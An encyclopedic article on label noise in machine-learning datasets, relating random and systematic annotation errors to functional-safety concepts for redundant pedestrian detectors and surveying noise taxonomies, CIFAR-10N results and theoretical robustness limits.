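# Systematic and random label noise, and the errors each makes trained models share

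## Labels, redundant channels and what "systematic" means in functional safety

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning model. In supervised learning, people label each example with the answer they want the model to give, then adjust the model until its answers agree with the labels. Labeling errors may be random, as when a tired annotator presses the wrong key, or they may follow a pattern, as when every annotator on a project skips people in wheelchairs because the instructions left them out.

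Whether label errors are random or patterned matters for safety when engineers rely on two models to back each other up. A common claim, true only under some conditions, is that random errors make the models fail on different inputs, so that each covers for the other, while patterned errors make them fail together. The claim needs careful wording because "random" and "systematic" mean different things in machine learning than in safety engineering.

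### Two pedestrian detectors

Suppose a car has a forward-facing camera and two pedestrian detectors, A and B. Each detector is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a patch of the camera image and classifies it as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "background". To build a detector, the developers pay annotators to assign one of these classes to each patch of recorded street images. A training program then runs the patches through the network, measures how far each output is from the recorded label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many passes through the dataset, the developers freeze the weights and install the network in the car. The training program has no access to the street itself, so it can only check the network's outputs against the recorded labels. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception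 System Development* (2025) ranks annotation among the most expensive and error-prone tasks in building such systems.

An image's clean label is the label it should have, and its noisy label is the one in the dataset, which may be right or wrong. The noise rate is the share of noisy labels that differ from the clean ones. For example, if 2,000 of 100,000 image patches are labeled with the wrong class, the noise rate is 2%.

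What an image "should" have depends on what the detector is for. A child on a billboard is a child to an image archive and background to a braking system. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) builds this into its definition of a labelling fault, whose probability is

p_lf = p(l_ds ≠ l | TAS),

where l_ds is the label in the dataset, l is the label one would expect given the model's intended purpose, and TAS restricts the count to situations within the model's intended scope of use. This is the noise rate, written as a probability.

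The paper uses this quantity because developers also use labels to test. If a test image is mislabelled and the detector makes the same mistake, the test counts a real failure as a success. The paper makes the worst-case assumption that every labelling fault hides a safety-related failure. The true failure rate can then exceed the measured one by up to the noise rate of the test data. For example, if a detector's measured failure rate is 1% and 2% of the test labels are wrong, its true failure rate may be as high as 3%.

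### What a comparator can catch

A and B are channels: components that perform the same function so that one can cover for the other's failure. The simplest way to use them is a comparator, a small program that receives both outputs and checks whether they are equal. If they differ, the car slows down or asks the driver to take over. The comparator knows nothing about the street either. Suppose a pedestrian stands in front of the camera:

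| Detector A | Detector B | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | pedestrian | equal | both right |
| background | pedestrian | different | one channel wrong, caught |
| background | cyclist | different | coincident failure, caught |
| background | background | equal | matching failure, missed |

A coincident failure is one in which both channels are wrong on the same input. A matching failure is a coincident failure in which both channels also give the same wrong output. The comparator receives the same signal in the first row as in the last, and no refinement of the comparison can distinguish the two cases, because neither channel contains the information needed to do so.

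With three classes, two detectors can both be wrong and still disagree. If they could only return "pedestrian" or "background", each input would have only one wrong answer, so whenever both detectors failed they would give the same output.

Acting on a disagreement between channels also carries a risk. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example about traffic-sign detection for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) points out that a car stopping for a sign that does not exist raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Designers therefore cannot make the car brake at every doubt, so both channels have to be right at once most of the time.

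### Random and systematic failures in the safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic control systems. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which defines its terms in Part 4 of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Carmakers use an adaptation of it, ISO 26262, whose terms are defined in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Both standards separate random hardware failures from systematic failures.

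The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, which reproduces the IEC wording, defines a random hardware failure as one "occurring at a random time" through degradation of the hardware, such as a cracked solder joint or a dried-out capacitor. Two identical circuit boards from one production line will fail at different times, and engineers can estimate the failure rate but can't predict when a particular board will fail. The glossary defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES* gives a software bug, a missing requirement and a wrong connection in a circuit diagram as examples. If a board fails because its diagram is wrong, a replacement built to the same diagram will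 fail in the same way.

ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability modelling, distinguishes systematic from random failures by their probability. A systematic failure occurs with probability 1 when certain conditions hold, according to the definition reproduced in *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary.

A systematic failure happens with probability 1 once its triggering conditions occur, but it can still be rare, because those conditions may come up only once in a year of driving, and unpredictably. A detector can therefore miss 3% of pedestrians even though each miss is deterministic. The 3% measures how often difficult pedestrians turn up, and the same image would produce the same miss again. This also explains why the usual reliability calculations leave out systematic failures. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the calculations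 that engineers use to verify a safety integrity level, the standard's grade of required reliability, cover random hardware faults, whereas systematic failures occur every time. Developers mostly guard against these with reviews, testing and a disciplined process.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Redundancy works well against random hardware failures because two boards rarely fail by chance at the same time. It works badly when one event disables both. ISO 26262 calls this a common-cause failure, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines as the failure of two or more elements from a single specific event or root cause. A cascading failure differs in that one element's failure causes another's.

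Engineers put a number on the exposure with the beta factor. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines it as the fraction of the failure rate that a single cause accounts for and that disables every device in a redundant group at once. In symbols,

λ_cc = β · λ,

where λ is the failure rate of one channel and λ_cc is the rate at which one cause defeats all of them. ABB's example is a set of three flow transmitters, arranged so that two must agree, in a room that overheats. To take made-up numbers, if each channel fails once in a million hours and β is 5%, a shared cause defeats the whole group once in twenty million hours. Adding more channels in the same hot room does nothing to that figure, so β·λ is a floor under what redundancy can achieve.

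Common-mode failure is a related term with differing definitions. Semiconductor Engineering lists it as a type of common-cause failure in which several items fail in the same mode. ISO/TR 12489 requires only that different items fail in the same way, and allows the causes to differ. This looser definition is closest to a matching failure, which is defined by the outputs, whatever their cause. With three classes there are only two wrong answers, so detectors A and B can both wrongly return "background" for unrelated reasons. The number of inputs on which both detectors fail therefore doesn't give β directly, because some of those failures coincide by chance.

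### One label error, followed into the car

In machine learning, "random" and "systematic" describe how wrong labels are distributed over a dataset. Label noise is random if every label is equally likely to be flipped to any other class, and systematic if the errors depend on the class or the content of the image. In functional safety, the same words describe how a finished component fails, so an error can be random in the machine learning sense and systematic in the functional safety sense.

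Suppose a tired annotator labels a patch showing a man in a grey coat as "background", and the mistake has nothing to do with what the patch shows. ISO/TR 12489, as reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Maintenance Plan*, counts human slips from inattention, stress or tiredness as random failures, so at this point the error is random in both functional safety and machine learning terms. The wrong label is then stored in the dataset and used on every training pass. Suppose the network learns it and the developers then freeze the weights.

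From then on the detector is a fixed function. Given that image, it returns "background" every time, in every car that runs the same weights. Restarting the computer or fitting a new camera of the same type does not help. To remove the failure, the developers must correct the label and retrain, which is a change to the design. The failure therefore meets every part of the safety definition of a systematic failure. The annotator's slip was random, but knowing this does not help an engineer predict how the installed detector will behave.

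Two conditions are doing work in that story. First, the network has to learn the wrong label, and many networks do not: thousands of correctly labelled pedestrians in similar coats may outweigh one flip, in which case the label error leads to no failure at all. Second, no camera delivers exactly the same pixels twice, so in practice "the same input" means a neighbourhood of similar images, and that neighbourhood may be wide or very narrow. (A network that deliberately randomises its computation at run time would also break the strict determinism, though most of its errors would still recur.)

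Fixed weights also weaken the redundancy gained by looking at the same object repeatedly. The traffic-sign example in Hawkins requires correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres, and it relies on the decision software receiving results from several frames of each sign. Successive frames of one sign look much alike, so a network that misreads the first is likely to misread the next few. Five misses in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if misses were independent, when the probability would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million.

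A second detector is a better safeguard than a second frame only to the extent that it differs from the first. A copy of A with the same weights adds no protection against an error A learned from a wrong label. A separately trained B may add some, but if both learned from the same dataset, an annotator's slip is a single root cause that can affect both channels. If both then miss the man in the grey coat as a result, the event is a common-cause failure, whether or not the slip was random. How often that happens depends on how the two networks learn from the same wrong label, which the safety definitions don't address.

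One objection is that the missed pedestrian belongs under a companion standard, ISO 21448, and is not a systematic fault. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when perception and decision software falls short of its task, and it calls these shortfalls functional insufficiencies. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), under ISO 21448 they should not be equated with the faults of ISO 26262, because the two call for different measures. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also keeps them separate from systematic failures. The objection is fair about which process a developer should follow, but the failure is still deterministic, which is what matters for redundancy.

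### Label errors under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), covers both cases for road vehicles. According to its introduction, it applies tailored or extended clauses of ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and an extension of ISO 21448 to functional insufficiencies, and adds a causal model of where insufficiencies come from. Its scope statement lists "output insufficiencies" alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. Clause 11 covers datasets and includes a long subsection on dataset safety analysis.

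According to Hawkins, the clause requires developers to define a life cycle for each dataset, analyse the dataset for "dataset insufficiencies", and specify countermeasures. The analysis must cover the root causes of these insufficiencies and their potential to violate a safety requirement. Wrong labels count as one dataset insufficiency among others, and the requirements neither name them nor distinguish random label errors from patterned ones.

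The worked example uses about 52,000 images from German roads in 43 classes. Hawkins describes the mostly manual labelling as susceptible to human error and expects errors to become more likely as the team grows and practices vary. The countermeasures are to train all labelling staff, particularly on partly hidden signs, and to check a random sample of labels. The training targets a patterned error. The sample can be used to estimate the noise rate, but a checker who follows the same mistaken instruction as the annotators will approve the mistakes it causes.

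*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the dataset properties that developers are to ensure under ISO/PAS 8800, including accuracy, correctness, completeness and independence. It recommends two established techniques for finding label errors. In HAZOP, analysts apply guidewords such as "No", "Less" and "Wrong" to each dataset requirement and ask what would follow. In FMEA, they trace each possible defect, including labelling errors, to its effect on the system. The paper acknowledges that FMEA may miss interactions between failures. This is a serious gap here, because one wrong label that reaches two channels is such an interaction. In fault tree analysis, which Semiconductor Engineering names as the method for common-mode failures, analysts work backward from the hazard and can identify a shared dataset as a possible cause of failure in both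 channels.

In the list of properties, "independence" concerns information leaking between datasets. The violations that Abbaspour and colleagues describe are neighbouring video frames split between training and test data, or data drawn entirely from the same streets and weather. Two pedestrian detectors trained on the same wrong labels could easily pass that check.

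## Three kinds of label noise: uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent

Dividing label errors into random and patterned ones leaves open what the pattern follows. Researchers on label noise sort it by what the chance of an error depends on: nothing at all, the class of the input, or the individual input. One probability covers every case,

T_ij(x) = P(ỹ = j | y = i, x),

where x is the input, y its clean label and ỹ its noisy label. T_ij(x) is the chance that an input x of class i enters the dataset as class j, so T_ii(x) is the chance of a correct label. With the pedestrian detectors' three classes, the values at a given x fill a table of three rows and three columns, the transition matrix. It has one row per clean label, and each row adds up to 1. The kinds of noise differ in how much this matrix may vary.

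### The three definitions

Under uniform noise the matrix is the same for every input, and no class is special. With K classes and noise rate ε,

T_ii = 1 − ε, and T_ij = ε / (K − 1) for every wrong class j.

Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, describe this as a coin and a die. A biased coin decides whether the label is wrong, and if it is, a fair die with K − 1 faces picks the wrong class. At a noise rate of 10%:

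| Clean label | recorded as pedestrian | recorded as cyclist | recorded as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cyclist | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| background | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Some recipes for uniform noise draw the new label from all K classes, including the correct one. A nominal noise rate of 30% then changes only 20% of the labels in a three-class dataset, because a third of the draws return the original label. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, describe symmetric noise (another name for uniform noise) this way, but their formula, η/(k − 1), fits a draw from only the wrong classes. Noise rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

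Under class-conditional noise the matrix is still the same for every input, but its rows can contain any probabilities. Suppose annotators often take cyclists for pedestrians and rarely get background wrong:

| Clean label | recorded as pedestrian | recorded as cyclist | recorded as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| cyclist | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| background | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

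Under class-conditional noise, the noise rate of the whole dataset is the average of the per-class rates, weighted by how common each class is. If 20% of patches show pedestrians, 5% cyclists and 75% background, the overall rate is 3.5%, although annotators mislabel one cyclist in five. Frénay and Verleysen warn that the labels of a rare class can be almost always wrong even when the overall rate is low.

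Strictly, uniform noise is a special case of class-conditional noise in which every class has the same error rate and its errors are spread evenly over the other classes. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, call the noise asymmetric when some wrong labels are more likely than others. Pair noise is the most extreme version, in which all the errors of a class go to one other class.

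With instance-dependent noise, the matrix T(x) can differ from one image to the next. For example, annotators might mislabel 2% of sharp pedestrians and 30% of blurred ones. If a tenth of the pedestrians are blurred, the noise rate for the whole class is about 5%, the same as in the pedestrian row above. A class-conditional process and an instance-dependent one can have identical average matrices, so estimating the matrix from a dataset does not show which process produced the noise.

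### From Angluin and Laird to a common taxonomy

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) credits symmetric noise to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird's *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988) and class-conditional noise to Blum and Mitchell (1998). Statisticians had worked on the problem earlier. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) cites work going back to a 1954 article on misclassification in two-by-two tables, including a 1974 article by Peter Lachenbruch on "non-random misclassification models". The idea that errors might depend on the input is therefore older than the machine-learning literature on uniform flips.

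In 2014, Frénay and Verleysen arranged these cases in one scheme, borrowed from research on missing data. In that field, Schafer and Graham had discussed whether a value goes missing for no reason, for a reason visible in the other data, or because of the value itself. Frénay and Verleysen added a variable E that records whether a label is wrong, and classified the noise by what E depends on. Labels are "noisy completely at random" (NCAR) if E depends on nothing, "noisy at random" (NAR) if it depends only on the true class, and "noisy not at random" (NNAR) if it also depends on the input.

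The middle name is unfortunate. "Noisy at random" noise can be as patterned as the cyclist matrix above, so "random" has yet another meaning here, beyond the two that already separate machine learning from functional safety. *Noise Models in Classification*, a later extension of the taxonomy, complains that many noise models have no name and that known ones go by several. The main equivalents are:

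| Kind of noise | Frénay and Verleysen | Song and colleagues | Medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | NCAR, with the wrong class drawn evenly | symmetric | nondifferential |
| class-conditional | NAR | asymmetric | nondifferential |
| instance-dependent | NNAR | instance-dependent | differential |

The scheme leaves out deliberate sabotage and assumes that labelling errors are independent of each other. A faulty instruction that affects a thousand images at once can still fit that assumption if we treat the instruction as part of T(x), so that annotators who follow it have a high chance of error on each image it covers. Frénay and Kabán wrote in the same year that nobody yet knew if and when each kind of noise was the most realistic.

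### When the wrong label is the most probable one

Under instance-dependent noise, a network that predicts the most common label among similar images is wrong only where that label is wrong. If annotators label blurred pedestrians as background 30% of the time, about seventy of a hundred similar blurred patches still carry the label "pedestrian", and the network gets them right. But if the labelling guideline defines a pedestrian as a person on foot and does not mention scooters, annotators might record ninety-five of a hundred people on scooters as background. The network then predicts "background" for a person on a scooter, even though it has learned its data correctly.

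For two classes, Menon and colleagues proved how far the blurred case generalises. Let η(x) be the probability that patch x shows a pedestrian rather than background, and let annotators flip its label with probability f(x), whichever label is right. The probability of a recorded "pedestrian" is

η̄(x) = (1 − f(x))·η(x) + f(x)·(1 − η(x)).

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

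η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x))·(η(x) − ½).

If f(x) is below one half everywhere, the factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive and the two differences have the same sign. The label that is truly more probable is then also more probable in the dataset, however much f varies between images. The noise can still increase a classifier's error. Menon and colleagues show that the excess error on clean labels is at most the excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2f, where f is the highest flip rate for any image. With flips of up to 30%, a classifier that falls one percentage point short of the best possible on noisy labels may fall as much as 2.5 points short on clean ones. With flips of up to 45%, it may fall as much as 10 points short.

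The result applies only when the classifier picks the more probable label, which means using a 50% threshold. With a 30% flip rate, a blurred patch that certainly shows background has a 30% chance of being labelled "pedestrian". A car that brakes whenever the estimated probability of a pedestrian exceeds 20% would therefore brake for every blurred patch. The theorem also assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the best classifier, and that annotators err equally often in both directions on a given image.

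The scooter case differs from the blurred one in its most probable recorded label. A consistently mislabelled region is a set of similar inputs whose most probable recorded label is wrong. In terms of the transition matrix, if the inputs have clean label i and we average T(x) over them, this means that some wrong class j has a larger average T_ij than the average T_ii.

The noise rate is a poor guide to whether a dataset contains such a region. Suppose again that 2,000 of 100,000 patches carry a wrong label, a noise rate of 2%, and vary only where the errors fall:

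| Where the 2,000 errors fall | Kind of noise | Share of wrong labels there | Most probable label there |
|---|---|---|---|
| evenly over all 100,000 patches | uniform | 2% | right |
| on the 40,000 pedestrians, recorded as cyclists | class-conditional | 5% | right |
| on about 6,700 blurred patches | instance-dependent | 30% | right |
| on 2,100 people on scooters | instance-dependent | 95% | wrong |

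Frénay and Verleysen had noticed the possibility in the last row, where the expected error probability is almost zero even though errors peak sharply in certain regions.

Majority voting moves every region toward its most probable label, so extra annotators reduce errors on the blurred patches but increase them on the scooters. If three people label each blurred patch independently, with two possible labels and a 30% chance of error, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. For the scooters, where each annotator errs with probability 95%, the majority is wrong more than 99% of the time.

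The definition depends on judging which inputs count as similar and what the clean label should be. If all pedestrians are grouped together, the scooter errors make up only a few percent of the labels and the group no longer meets the definition, so the set has to be about as narrow as the distinctions the network can draw. The clean label depends on what the detector is meant to detect, and a developer who thinks that excludes people on scooters would not call these labels wrong.

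### CIFAR-10N: asking people to label the same images three times

Datasets rarely include both clean labels and the mistakes people would naturally make, so for years researchers mostly studied noise they had generated themselves. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected human labelling mistakes for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, a base rate of three cents per ten images to label the 50,000 training images. Three different workers labelled each image, and 747 took part in total. The researchers blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and did not use the official labels to reject anyone's work.

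CIFAR-10N includes several versions of the labels. A single worker's label is wrong about 18% of the time. A majority vote of three workers lowers the noise rate to 9.03%. A "worst" version, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three gave one, has a noise rate of 40.21%.

To test whether the errors depend on more than the class, Wei and colleagues trained a network on the official labels and used its internal representation of each image to divide every class into five clusters of similar images. In each cluster they counted how often workers had chosen each label. Under class-conditional noise, the five clusters of deer should show the same mix of wrong answers, apart from chance variation. The researchers also generated artificial labels with the same average transition matrix. The human labels differed from the artificial ones by more than two clusterings of the artificial ones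 differed from each other (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ over all classes). The exact p-value means little because the ten repetitions behind it reuse the same human labels, but the difference was also significant in every individual class except "automobile".

The artificial labels also let Wei and colleagues measure what the dependence costs. They trained the same architecture, ResNet-34, on both kinds of label and tested it on clean images:

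| Training labels | Noise rate | Accuracy, human noise | Accuracy, artificial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| official | taken as 0% | 92.92% | – |
| majority vote | 9.03% | 87.77% | 92.12% |
| worst | 40.21% | 77.69% | 86.69% |

With the majority-vote labels, artificial noise lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and human noise by about five. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which images are mislabeled. The gap also depends on the training method. ELR, a method designed for noisy labels, was 0.51 to 1.64 points more accurate with the human labels than with the artificial ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the gap under ordinary training was only 1.20 points. So human noise is harder than artificial noise for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but not in every setting.

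Three labels per image are too few to show how many images are consistently mislabelled, but the published rates allow a rough estimate. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all right on 59.79%, so they agreed on the same wrong label for about half a percent, or some 240 images. The count is approximate because the published shares for one of the ten batches do not quite add up. Uniform noise at the same rates would produce three or four such images. Some of the 240 probably reflect classes that people confuse easily, and for others the official label may be wrong. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect from small regions in which most people choose the wrong label.

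CIFAR-100N, the companion dataset with one worker per image, contains whole classes of this kind. Among images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the label that workers chose most often was wrong. Class-conditional noise can produce such a region without depending on the individual image, if one row of its matrix gives a wrong label the highest probability.

### Sorting the hard cases

A tired annotator who presses the wrong key makes uniform errors only if the choice of key has nothing to do with the image, and allocating images at random helps to ensure that. Wei and colleagues split the images into ten random batches, and the noise rate of the first label ranged from 13.44% to 23.74% between batches. Because the batches were random, the difference probably comes from the annotators, and the researchers suspect that more workers deliberately submitted poor labels in the worst batch.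 If one annotator instead gets all the night-time footage at the end of a shift, tiredness produces instance-dependent noise. An annotator who clicks "background" whenever in doubt mislabels some pedestrians and cyclists but no background, so the noise is at least class-conditional.

In CIFAR-10N, annotators confuse trucks and automobiles roughly 25% to 30% of the time, far more often than other pairs. Confusion between two visually similar classes looks like a typical case of class-conditional noise, but it fits that description exactly only if every truck is equally likely to be mislabelled, and a pickup is probably more likely to be mislabelled than a lorry. The class-conditional model may still be a good enough approximation in some cases, since the feature test found no significant effect for automobiles or for about half of the classes in CIFAR-100N. At an error rate of 30%, the correct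 label also remains the most common one, unless the errors are concentrated on one type of vehicle.

An image with two valid labels is harder to categorise, because nobody has made a mistake. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tend to answer "man". Measured against the official label, the workers' answers make these images a consistently mislabelled region, although every recorded label is true. As with the child on the billboard, the solution is to decide what the label is for. Developers of a pedestrian detector face the same question about a person walking beside a bicycle, and have to answer it before they can count errors.

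A faulty guideline is the clearest source of consistent mislabelling, but its effect depends on which images are labelled with it. Suppose two contractors label the street images, and only one of them, which does 40% of the work, uses the guideline that omits scooters. If the images are assigned at random, about 38% of scooter riders are labelled as background, and the right label is still the most probable. If that contractor instead labels a whole city by itself, most of that city's scooter riders get the wrong label. This matters only if a network can tell the city from the image.

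A model's labelling errors are systematic, like those caused by a guideline, rather than random, like a tired annotator's. A frozen model always gives the same image the same label, so T(x) is 0 or 1 for every image, and if the model is wrong about a whole group of similar images, the whole group is mislabelled in the dataset. Researchers who want realistic artificial noise also use models as labellers, but the methods called "instance-dependent" differ in how they choose which images to mislabel. Ma and colleagues draw a flip rate for each image around the chosen noise rate, regardless of the image's content, and use a model only to choose the wrong class. At a noise rate of 30%, groups of similar images should therefore keep about 70% correct labels. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) uses a model to find the images that most resemble another class, and flips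 their labels.

The second recipe leaves errors that more data does not remove. In experiments on small pictures of clothing with 35% wrong labels, increasing the training data from 1% to all of it raised test accuracy from 70% to 89% under uniform noise. Under the flips chosen by the model, accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, with no gain after the first tenth of the data. This plateau would make sense if the wrong label is the most probable one near the borders between classes, though the experiment did not check that directly.

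### The 2026 benchmark with controlled corruptions

When a model labels data, it is usually unclear exactly why it mislabelled a given image. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, made the cause explicit by damaging the inputs of correctly labelled examples in known ways, for instance with blur, fog, low contrast or missing values. A small pool of different models then labelled the damaged versions, and the answer of one randomly chosen model became the recorded label. The benchmark has 90 settings across CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST and a table of census-type records.

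Islam and colleagues measured instance dependence by comparing each example's label probabilities with the average for its class. The measure is zero under class-conditional noise. It was positive in every setting, but any variation within a class is enough to make it positive. More surprisingly, it often levelled off or fell when the images were most heavily damaged, because the models gave many unrecognisable images much the same answer.

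The models' answers often concentrated in one class, which the researchers call an attractor class. Under moderate glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels as frosted glass does, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 30 percentage points, and only a fifth of the images with that label showed frogs. The overall noise rate was about 65%. If frogs make up a tenth of the images, as in CIFAR-10, then the models labelled roughly 36% of the images in the other nine classes "frog" and only about 30% correctly, so on average "frog" was more probable than the correct label for those classes. Mild frost on the same dataset gave a noise rate of about 10%, so the correct label must be the most probable one for most of those images. The benchmark therefore contains both kinds of instance-dependent noise, although all its labels come from the same procedure.

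Islam and colleagues compared their settings with an older benchmark in which deliberately imperfect models label undamaged images. At low and medium noise rates the two gave similar results. At about 48% noise they diverged:

| Benchmark and damage | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| older benchmark, none | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Islam and colleagues, low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
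| Islam and colleagues, pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

The figures are accuracies on clean test images for networks trained on undamaged images with the noisy labels. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two methods for training with noisy labels, treat examples that are hard to fit as probably mislabelled. When many images share the same wrong label for the same reason, that label is easy to fit, so the methods keep the errors and discard good examples. Ordinary training lost only a few points at this noise rate, except under the glass blur, where accuracy fell to 41.2%. Islam and colleagues conclude that the noise rate alone does not describe how difficult a benchmark is.

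These training experiments used only CIFAR-10, so the failures may not carry over to other data. The attractor classes also depend on which models label the images. A different pool might have labelled most of the blurred images "cat", and a network trained on those labels would have learned a different mistake.

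## Why random flips average out, and up to what rate

A network that averages over similar training inputs predicts their most probable recorded label, so label errors cause it to misclassify people on scooters but not blurred pedestrians. Uniform flips do not change the most probable label until they are so frequent that the labels carry no information about the true class. Flips that favour one class or one kind of image can change the most probable label at much lower rates.

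### The averaging argument

Let p_k be the true probability of class k for an input x, meaning the share of inputs like x that really belong to class k. Let q_k be the probability that the dataset records x as class k. Under uniform noise at rate ε with K classes, label k can arise in two ways. Either x belongs to class k and keeps its label, with probability (1 − ε)·p_k, or x belongs to another class and the error happens to land on k, with probability (1 − p_k)·ε/(K − 1). Together,

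q_k = ε/(K − 1) + (1 − Kε/(K − 1))·p_k.

The first term and the factor in front of p_k are the same for every class. As long as that factor is positive, the class with the largest p_k also has the largest q_k, and the factor is positive when

ε < (K − 1)/K.

With ten classes and a noise rate of 80%, an image that certainly shows a cat has a 20% chance of being labeled "cat" and an 8.9% chance of being labeled as each of the other nine classes, so "cat" is still more than twice as likely as any other label. At a noise rate of 90%, all ten labels are equally likely. This happens at 50% for two classes, 67% for the three classes of the pedestrian detectors, and 99.9% for a thousand classes.

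These limits are less surprising when new labels are drawn from all K classes, including the correct one. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that if r is the share of labels redrawn, the noise rate is r·(K − 1)/K. The limit is then r = 1, where every label is drawn at random. Below that, some labels still depend on the image.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved this for neural networks in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extending Gábor Lugosi's 1992 two-class result. At any uniform noise rate below (K − 1)/K, a network's error on clean labels converges to the lowest achievable error if its estimates of the label probabilities converge to the q_k as the dataset grows. Earlier proofs had established that the estimates converge for some networks, including some with more weights than training examples, provided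 the training procedure is set up suitably. The estimates need not converge if a network is trained until it reproduces every label.

The derivation treats each input separately, so it assumes a model flexible enough to give every kind of input its own answer. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why simpler models are also safe: random flips preserve the expected ranking of classifiers. With two classes, a classifier with true error e disagrees with a recorded label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is flipped. Its disagreement rate is therefore

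e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)e,

which rises with e. At 30% noise, a classifier with a 2% true error disagrees with 30.8% of the labels and one with a 5% true error with 32%. A training program that picks the lower figure picks the better classifier, even if neither is very good.

In practice, training minimises a smooth penalty, called a loss, instead of counting disagreements. Using a condition that Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2015, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* calls a loss symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant, whatever the network's output. With such a loss, random labels add only a constant to the average, so the network that is best on the noisy labels is also best on the clean ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is not symmetric, but it pushes the outputs of a sufficiently flexible network toward the q_k, whose order is still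 correct.

Two theoretical papers found the same limit for other training methods. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves it for a family of losses that maximise the estimated class probability. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) proves it for certain contrastive losses, which teach a network to give similar internal representations to images with the same label. For these contrastive losses, the factor 1 − Kε/(K − 1) is squared, as one would expect when training compares pairs of images and noise can affect both labels.

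The protection does not extend far beyond uniform noise. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that noise leaves the most probable class unchanged for every possible set of true probabilities only if it spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes and stays below the limit, though its rate may vary from image to image. If every input has one certain class, the correct label only has to be the most probable recorded label for each input. Class-conditional noise below its limit can therefore change the most probable class only for inputs whose class is uncertain.

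### The 50% limit for flips to a single class

Suppose every error in a class goes to the same wrong class, so that annotators always mistake a cat for a dog and never for a frog. A cat image then carries the label "cat" with probability 1 − ε and "dog" with probability ε, and "dog" wins as soon as ε exceeds 50%. It makes no difference how many other classes the dataset has. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call the number of wrong classes that receive a class's errors the spread, s. If the errors divide evenly among them, each wrong class gets ε/s, and the limit is

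ε < s/(s + 1).

| Wrong classes that receive the errors, out of nine | Limit for clear-cut images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 9 (uniform noise) | 90% |

Priebe and colleagues tested the first and last rows by training small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under uniform flips, accuracy declined very slowly until noise was close to 90%. When they relabeled each class k as class k + 1 with probability ε, the networks tolerated noise up to about 50%. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) repeated this comparison with the same rule and found that networks tolerated single-target flips at low rates but collapsed at higher ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 61.65% with uniform flips and 33.39% with single-target flips.

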